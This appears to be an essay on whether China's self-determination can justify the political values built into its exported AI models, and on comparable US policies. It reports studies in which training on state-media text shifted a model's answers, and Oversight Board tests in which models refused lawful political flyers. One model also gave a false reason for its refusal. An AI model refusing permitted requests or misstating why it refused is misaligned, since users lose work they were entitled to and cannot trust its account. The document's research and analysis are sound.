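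His agreement also covers only the copy he has. The Wire China reports that MiniMax has released its latest model under a licence that gives the company a share of particularly profitable uses. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposed Chinese export controls as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, argues that widespread adoption gives the Communist Party leverage over other countries "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Nderu's scaffolding is a partial answer, because a country with its own researchers and datasets could move to a different base model much more easily than one that only downloads each new release.

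### Whether a developer can agree for someone else

The student in Nairobi did not choose the model behind her study chatbot, so the objection that adoption is free holds for her only if the developer's choice counts as hers. A parent can agree to something for a child, and a lawyer can for a client who has given instructions, but a chatbot's developer has no such role for its users.

A defender can reply that sellers routinely choose ingredients for their customers. A baker can change flour without asking, and it would be odd for customers to complain that they never agreed to it. But if the new flour contains ground peanuts, the baker has to tell them. Customers who buy a loaf accept the ordinary choices that go into making bread, but not a hidden one that many of them would have wanted to know about.

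Whether the political views in a Chinese base model matter to users depends on the product built on it. In their November report, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee list everyday encounters with AI that most people never notice, such as a text from a pharmacy about a prescription. The views make no difference there, but they matter in a homework helper that answers questions about Chinese history. A pupil who uses the helper has not accepted those views just because the company that made it did.

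Some labels can mislead users about the model they are adopting. In February 2025 the Indian start-up Yotta launched a chatbot called myShakti and described it as India's first "sovereign" generative AI bot. Lingua Sinica found that it gave the same answers about China as the original DeepSeek model, including that China's human rights record in Xinjiang was one of "significant achievement and progress". When the testers asked about a decline in the press freedom index without naming a country, the chatbot gave an answer about China. "Sovereign" may have accurately described where Yotta kept its users' data, but an Indian user could easily have thought it applied to the answers too.

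Disclosure would solve part of the problem. Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies that offer an AI system to the public name the model it is built on. Smalley reports that the House chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing a system's components. Such a list would help a school's purchasing officer, but it would do less for a fourteen-year-old, who would need a plain warning that answers about Chinese politics may follow the Chinese government's line.

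Neither measure would help the Uyghur exile in Munich, since no user can accept a model's falsehoods about her people on her behalf.

### A national model on a Chinese base

Under premise 2, a people has authority over its own members, and its government, unlike a start-up, can exercise that authority. If Uganda's government knowingly adopted a model with Chinese positions in it, the Ugandan people might supply the authority that China lacks.

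States have borrowed from one another in this way before. In 1926 Turkey adopted a civil code taken largely from Switzerland's. Swiss legislators gained no authority over marriages in Ankara, because the code bound people in Turkey only through an act of the Turkish parliament. Turkey was then a one-party state, so whether its people had really decided is open to the same doubt as China's mandate. Similarly, any authority behind a Ugandan national model would come from Uganda. The effects might then be justified to Ugandans, but China's self-determination would not be what justified them.

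Turkish legislators could read the code before they voted on it, whereas officials who approve a model have no comparable text to read. In January 2025 India's IT minister said that Indian companies could host DeepSeek's model locally. India had already banned more than 300 Chinese apps, so this was a deliberate decision. Lingua Sinica then asked myShakti several times who owns Demchok, part of the disputed Himalayan border. It sometimes answered that Demchok had been Chinese since ancient times and sometimes that it was part of the Indian region of Ladakh. An Indian government would be very unlikely to choose the first answer, so the minister's approval of the model did not make its positions India's own.

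Other governments' choices vary in how closely they resemble a people's decision. Singapore's comes closest, because its national AI programme has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, which gave its officials real alternatives and some basis for comparing them. Japan's case is weaker, because citizens can't question their government about a choice they haven't heard of. Homeland Security News Wire reports that people learned from configuration files that Rakuten had built its publicly funded model on DeepSeek.

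It is doubtful that anyone in Indonesia has decided that the country should rely on Chinese AI models. The government has handed the drafting of its national AI strategy to a non-governmental organisation, and it has no clear, enforceable rules on AI development. Christian Guntur Lebang of the Jakarta think tank Lab45 told The Wire China that Indonesian developers think Claude is better, but "they will always pick the cheapest one". If enough of them do, the country will come to rely on Chinese models through thousands of separate purchases.

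On Margalit and Raz's account, a receiving people may choose badly, but someone must have decided to adopt the model, knowing roughly what it contains and having an alternative, and the public must be able to challenge that decision. By that standard, Singapore could plausibly claim authority for the positions in a model that it knows about and keeps. Most adoption so far has been private and piecemeal, and falls far short of the standard.

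### Adopters who add their own restrictions

People who are free to change a model can also make it refuse other questions. Krutrim's version of DeepSeek-R1 would discuss China but not Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. It gave Lingua Sinica's testers a stock apology when they asked who he was or about accusations against his government. The original R1 answered such questions in detail when the testers ran it outside DeepSeek's servers. Colville and colleagues later wrote that Indian "LLMs" built on DeepSeek had refused questions about Modi's democratic record, but only Krutrim's did so in the original test. Yotta's myShakti listed the criticisms of Modi in full, including his "authoritarian" style of leadership.

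Lingua Sinica suggests that Indian regulation explains the difference. A government advisory of March 2024 told developers not to let their systems threaten "the integrity of the electoral process". Officials later said it applied only to large platforms, which would probably include Krutrim but not a start-up like Yotta. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The testers asked each question only twice. Krutrim's own model, V2, also gave a critical answer about India's fall in the press freedom rankings, although the company was subject to the same advisory. Before Krutrim offered DeepSeek, an earlier Krutrim chatbot had avoided that question when The Telegraph Online asked it. The refusals may therefore reflect the company's caution, which varied from product to product. They also didn't require a Chinese base model, since a company can add a filter for the prime minister's name to any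 model.

The case from the United Arab Emirates is more troubling. Colville and colleagues asked a model that a university there had built on Qwen2.5 about abuses the country had committed in prisons in Yemen. The English answer gave the facts. The Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable, cited the government's denial of any wrongdoing, and recommended investigating the allegations "objectively". Colville and colleagues compare this to Chinese government rhetoric, but its source is unclear. The university may have trained the model to answer this way, or the model may have learned the official denials from Arabic news reports.

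Krutrim's DeepSeek mainly reflected Krutrim's values, perhaps chosen with the Indian government in mind. myShakti still reflected DeepSeek's. NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot, mixed official Chinese positions with its makers' views on religion. In each case, the values that govern the user depend on who last had both the means and a reason to change the model, and that is almost never the user. Foong is right that governments and companies can control open weights, but their control does not make the people who use their products any freer.

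Calling such restrictions self-determination raises the same doubts as it does for China's mandate. India holds competitive elections, so a restriction passed by its parliament would more plausibly be the people's own choice. But a company's unexplained refusal is not a law, and voters who can't find out what critics say about their prime minister are less able to judge him. The UAE model also recreates the original problem, with the UAE in China's place. Someone in Yemen who asks it in Arabic about the prisons is an outsider to the UAE, whose decisions have no authority over them.

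### Refusing the models

A people that doesn't want the models can try to keep them out, but so far governments have mostly limited their own use. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan have restricted DeepSeek on government devices, mainly over data security, according to ChinaFile. In the United States, an order made public in October 2026 barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

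The House chairs want to extend this to all Chinese-developed models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises their November recommendations. The government would ban the models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The chairs are mainly concerned about security and dependence, not a model's output about Xinjiang.

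Self-determination supports limits like these fairly easily. A government has to choose tools for its own offices, and none of these measures would stop an American from downloading Qwen at home. Kenya's education ministry could keep Chinese models out of state schools while leaving everyone else free to use them.

A general ban is harder to defend, because it restricts the people it is meant to protect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an American ban could violate the constitutional protection of speech, since the models are freely available online (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that even so, any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections. Daniel Remler of CNAS says action against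 the models could harm the start-ups that rely on them. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former Apple chief privacy officer, calls the models "raw materials" and told Semafor that CTGT's findings on distillation call into question whether banning them makes sense.

The reason for a ban also matters. The US State Department says that Chinese models are designed to advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent, a claim the Chinese embassy in London calls baseless. If Washington banned Qwen for its answers about Taiwan, American officials would be deciding which political answers Americans may get from an AI model, much as Chinese officials do at home. An American who wanted to use Qwen could object to that, though the Chinese government could hardly do so given its own doctrine of cyber sovereignty. A ban on security grounds, for example because a model writes unsafe code, would avoid this objection.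 It would also have to end once the developer fixed the model, whatever the model said about Taiwan.

A ban might not work in any case, because no one can control weights once they are published, a problem Khawam (2026) raises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Airbnb would probably obey, but a hobbyist with a saved copy might not.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has suggested a way to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models without banning them. In a post quoted in Global Times' *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, he wrote that the government need only direct every agency to issue "soft law" that creates fear, uncertainty and doubt. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presents the post as part of an American campaign to frighten companies away. Whether or not there is such a campaign, the method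 would be a poor example of self-determination, because companies would drop the models in response to vague official warnings, and there might be no rule for voters to reject or courts to review.

Publishing accurate test results is different, because it gives developers some of the knowledge they need to give real consent. A bill moving through Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An agency with that job may be tempted to exaggerate the risks, but CAISI did report that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English.

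Better alternatives would probably do more than any ban to make adoption a free choice. The House chairs propose a national initiative to build American open-weight models with public computing power. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead suggests that American laboratories get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security and, in return, release capable open models on a predictable schedule. A Kenyan developer could then compare two affordable models and reject one for its politics. By his own account, Simons would have had no business if Kenya had banned Chinese models before he started. His customers use JibuDocs to search legal records and probably never ask it about Xinjiang.

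## How far the conclusion extends

People in Nairobi use American models as well as Chinese ones, and the American government also has views about which values those models should reflect. If the argument is sound, it should apply to any state that defends a value mandate as self-government. It is unclear whether the argument shows only that self-determination cannot justify the mandate's effects abroad, or whether it also counts against having the mandate at all.

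### American rules for federal buyers

The nearest American equivalent to a value mandate is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as Vikings.

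The American rule applies only to government purchases, so a developer that fails the test can still sell the same model to everyone else. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A Chinese company can avoid its mandate only by not offering its model to the public in mainland China. An American vendor can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgements, for example by showing the agency the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. Moonshot AI would still have to uphold the core socialist values if it disclosed that it disagreed with them.

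*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out the detailed rules. The Department of Energy (2026) passed them on to its purchasing staff in May 2026. Agencies do not have to apply the two principles to models they get under a free open-source licence, though they should check such models before using them. The rules therefore matter less for the open-weight models that a developer in Nairobi might download than for the commercial services that agencies pay for.

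They could still affect people abroad. The government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios (2025) points out, so companies have a reason to consider its wishes when deciding what their models will produce. The Brennan Center (2025), an American legal institute, expects the order to promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A company that retrained its main model to win a federal contract would also change the answers its Kenyan customers get. It could instead sell agencies a separate version. It isn't possible to tell from the text of the order which option companies have chosen, just as it wasn't possible to tell from the Chinese rules what was in Kimi's weights.

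A defender might say that Americans, through the president they elected, may decide which tools their civil servants use. This is an appeal to self-determination, so the argument applies to it. The appeal covers federal offices but does not support changing what a Kenyan reads. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries". He had some authority to speak for the American people, but not for other countries.

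A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), justifies the order as protecting Americans from outputs that ideology has made less accurate. Like the defence of China's official positions as true, this justification could in principle also cover effects in Kenya, but its defenders would have to show that the models had become more accurate.

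### A proposed rule on hidden steering

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, wants to go beyond purchasing. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) invited comments on a proposal to treat a company as possibly deceptive if it distorts its model's output for an undisclosed ideological purpose. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), a company may avoid liability by describing its model's aims truthfully, but the description must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A company that does this could therefore still sell a model with almost any political outlook.

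Under the FTC's proposed rule, officials would have to decide which answers were distorted. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* adds that the FTC has no test to tell a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. If officials treated their own side of a political dispute as the accurate one, the rule would come much closer to a value mandate. The FTC had not adopted the rule by early September.

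### Open models founded on American values

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on the same day as the purchasing order, calls for leading open models "founded on American values". Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) infers that Washington wants other countries to choose these models over Chinese ones. The plan describes open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025). A separate order issued that day, listed by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, promoted exports of what its title calls the "American AI Technology Stack".

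The American government has openly said that it wants influential models with American values, which is stronger evidence of deliberate projection than anything public about China's exported models. But its plan only encourages developers to build such models, whereas Chinese companies that serve the mainland public have to follow China's mandate.

A people's right to govern itself gives other peoples no reason to adopt its values, so self-determination could not support *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan instead gives strategic and commercial reasons, and its White House page refers to uses of AI "that the world wants to emulate". A defender of the plan therefore needs another justification, such as the merit of the values or the free choice of foreign users, and defenders of Chinese exports can use the same ones. The plan also calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist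 Party talking points, and foreign governments would have as good a reason to test American models for Washington's talking points.

### Values that companies choose

Most of the values in American models come from the companies that make them, and companies under the same law can make very different choices. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked models for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders. Grok 4 Fast, from the American company xAI, almost never refused, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 usually did. xAI aims to maximise users' control, whereas Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

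A defender of China's mandate may reply that the core socialist values at least have a people's support, while Claude's values have only Anthropic's. That may be an advantage in Dalian, but not for the student in Nairobi, who is not part of that people. Both Anthropic and the Chinese state must justify their influence on her in some other way.

Differences among companies do give her more choice. If Claude won't offer an opinion, she can ask Grok. But Chinese companies that serve the mainland public all have to meet the same standard, so she may gain little by switching from Kimi to Qwen.

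| Source of the values | How a company can avoid conforming | Main justification | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's mandate on public services | Give up the mainland public | Self-determination, truth or stability | Yes, when a defender uses self-determination to justify effects abroad |
| US purchasing order | Give up federal contracts, or disclose its judgements | Accuracy, or a government's choice of its own tools | Only if a defender uses self-determination to justify effects abroad |
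| Proposed FTC rule | Disclose the steering | Consumer protection | No |
| US plan for open models | Ignore the plan | Strategic and commercial advantage | No |
| A company's own values | Change them | Freedom to design a product, and users' choice | No |

A "no" in the last column means only that the policy's defenders were not relying on self-determination, not that the policy is justified.

### Chinese state media in American models

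A government can also influence a model without regulating the company that makes it. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced text from China's propaganda system into American models. They began with about 730,000 articles. The Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted some for newspapers, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

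Waight and colleagues compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with the articles. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

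American companies rarely reveal what their models were trained on, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state material and gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included the state material.

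Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80 per cent of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web text, so the Chinese language alone cannot explain the change.

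The researchers also looked for the same tilt in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. When the subject was not China, they picked that answer about half the time, as they would by chance. A wider comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the country's language rather than in English.

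The 37-country result is only a correlation, and outsiders can't tell how closely the Llama experiment resembles the way companies train their products. Waight and colleagues rest their case on six studies taken together. They believe the influence has so far been unintended, but they worry that governments will learn to exploit it.

China's control of its press can therefore affect a Canadian who uses only American models. A defender might call that control self-government, but premise 2 would limit that claim as it does for the AI mandate. The Chinese state is less responsible here, though, because American companies collected the text and chose to train on it. Text from many countries' newspapers ends up in training data, and few people would ask each country to justify that to the world. The Chinese case is more troubling because someone reading a model's answer, unlike a reader of a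 state newspaper, cannot see where the wording came from.

### Foreign speech laws and a user in Australia

The Oversight Board studied another way a state's restrictions can spread. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, in English and from an Australian internet address. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, either have no such laws or do not enforce them. The Board collected 13,524 answers, including those to its questions about opinions and violence.

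The models refused 34 per cent of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent for the others. For China alone, the figure was 45 per cent (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). These are averages, and refusal rates varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
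|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Maverick, an American open-weight model, had a slightly larger gap than either of the Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but complied with all five requests for one against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. *An Export We Don't Want*, a later Oversight Board post on the tests, calls this effect "censorship-by-proxy".

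The Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off their content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. This adds to the evidence that some of DeepSeek's restrictions are in its weights. It also fits the earlier finding that American models refuse more often when a request concerns China.

The developer's country mattered more when the models gave opinions. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. The figure was 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. These samples are small, but the contrast is very large. A user who counted only refusals might think that Llama's and DeepSeek's answers had the same political slant.

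The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals. Speech laws cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, which protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The models may have learned caution from their training text, or developers may have wanted to protect users from arrest. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that neither these tests nor the Nature study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies.

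If no government required the refusals, the argument about value mandates does not apply to them. Thailand's right to govern itself would not justify a refusal in Brisbane even if Thailand had asked for it, so Google needs a different reason. The user's safety is a good reason if she is in Bangkok, but a weak one if she is planning a lawful protest in Brisbane.

### Whether the mandate can stay at home

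On a narrow reading of the argument's conclusion, self-determination cannot justify the mandate's effects on outsiders, but whatever justified the mandate in Dalian still justifies it there. On a wide reading, those effects also count against the mandate in Dalian, because China cannot impose the mandate without causing them.

The choice between the two readings depends on whether a state could apply its mandate at home without building it into the models it exports. If companies could confine official positions to service filters or a domestic version, the domestic defence would stand, and only the decision to export those positions anyway would need a separate justification. If companies could not confine them, any judgement of the mandate would have to weigh the burden on outsiders against the value of self-government in China, and neither would automatically outweigh the other.

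The Oversight Board notes that social media companies sometimes comply with a restrictive law by blocking a post in one country and leaving it up elsewhere. A service filter could likewise restrict a model's answers in one country only, because the filter is not part of the exported weights.

A filter alone would not satisfy the whole mandate. It can block an answer about Xinjiang but can't easily write an acceptable one, and the Chinese standard limits how many questions about the country's politics a service may refuse. A system prompt could produce some acceptable answers and, like a filter, it would not be released with the weights. The remaining obstacle is that the standard tests a model's direct output, before any filter, but the government could change it to test the whole service instead.

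A separate domestic version would preserve more of the mandate. DeepSeek's R1-Zero contains almost no guidance, which suggests that much of it is added during post-training. A company could save its model before that stage, then post-train one copy for the mainland and another for export. The export version would probably get back into China, which is the state's best reason to object. However, American open-weight models and versions of DeepSeek with the refusals removed are already online, so the export version would widen an existing gap in the state's control. The mandate would still bind any company that used the export version to serve the mainland public.

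China could also keep its mandated values from reaching users abroad entirely by not releasing the weights. Sentai Simons would then lose the cheap model behind his document business in Kenya, and he would surely rather have it with its restrictions than not at all. Any weighing therefore has to include what outsiders gain from the releases, but it has to count the Uyghur exile's losses separately, since his savings don't compensate her.

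### What an exporter could do

The most direct remedy is to release a version without the political training. The cheapest way is to publish the base model, as Alibaba already does for many Qwen models, but a small developer may not be able to turn it into a useful assistant. A finished export version would need a second round of post-training and testing for each release, which costs much less than pretraining.

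The political difficulty for the company may be greater than the technical one. It would be publishing, under its own name, a model that freely discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, and officials could cause it trouble even if it had broken no rule. The state could remove much of that risk by telling companies that they may release such versions.

Removing the refusals would not be enough. Colville and colleagues found that altered models which no longer refused still gave answers shaped by official guidance, so the company would also have to leave out the training that produces such answers.

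Companies have their own duties under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Oversight Board applies. Under these principles, a company facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. A Chinese company would face little legal conflict over a separate export version, because the 2023 Measures do not require it to restrict what people in Kenya read.

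A company could also disclose what it restricted. Under the OMB memorandum on American government purchasing, an agency may ask a vendor what training took place abroad and what changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations. Alibaba could publish that information. An American company could do the same and add any changes it made to win federal contracts. Writing such a document would take little extra work for a Chinese company, which already has to assess its service against 31 official risks. Publishing it would be harder, since a list of subjects that a model avoids also reveals what the government does not want people to discuss.

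The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, and to name the country responsible. A provider can do this on its own website, but a downloaded model would have to generate the notice itself, and models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it would refuse for any political figure "regardless of country", but it made one against Trump. For downloaded models, the company's written documentation is a more reliable place for the information, although it helps the student in Nairobi only if the developer of her chatbot passes it on.

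A company can disclose only the restrictions it knows about. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against the king of Cambodia, and quite possibly nobody at Meta decided that it should. A company can find such restrictions by testing. The Board's study needed at most 14,000 answers, which a large laboratory could generate very cheaply. Most of the work was in deciding which answers were refusals, and software did this with 97 per cent accuracy on a sample that people had also labelled.

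A Chinese exporter would need broader tests, including matched requests about China and other countries, checks for guided answers, and coverage of every language the company advertises. For Qwen3 that would be 119 languages, and Alibaba may have few staff who could judge an answer about Xinjiang in Swahili. The company could start with the most widely used languages and state which ones it had not tested. Because the weights are public, outsiders could repeat the tests and expose a company that had published only flattering results.

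### What filtered training data would leave in place

Even a carefully made export version would share its pretraining with the domestic one. The Chinese standard also limits political material in the training data, so some accounts of sensitive events may be missing from it, and leaving out the political post-training cannot restore them. The export version might therefore guess when asked about a jailed dissident.

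Text from state media would also remain. Excluding official websites would not be enough to remove it, because only 12 per cent of the matching documents Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news domains. They also cite research suggesting that the influence of particular training material is hard to undo without damaging the model. A second pretraining run on different data would avoid the problem, but it could nearly double the model's cost, which is too much to demand of a company that gives the weights away.

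Adding text is more realistic. If 6,400 scripted articles could shift Llama 2's answers in Beijing's favour, documents from independent sources might shift a Chinese model's answers the other way. Waight and colleagues did not test this, and a much larger model already trained on a great deal of Chinese text would probably need far more documents.

Some influence would remain after all these steps, and its harm to outsiders would have to be weighed against the value of the domestic rules. That harm might be modest, since American models show a similar tilt in Chinese, and the domestic defence could well still hold. An exporter that had taken none of the steps would be harder to excuse. A company can check before release whether its model denies that the Xinjiang camps existed. If it does, the company can try to correct that answer or at least warn the people who download the weights.
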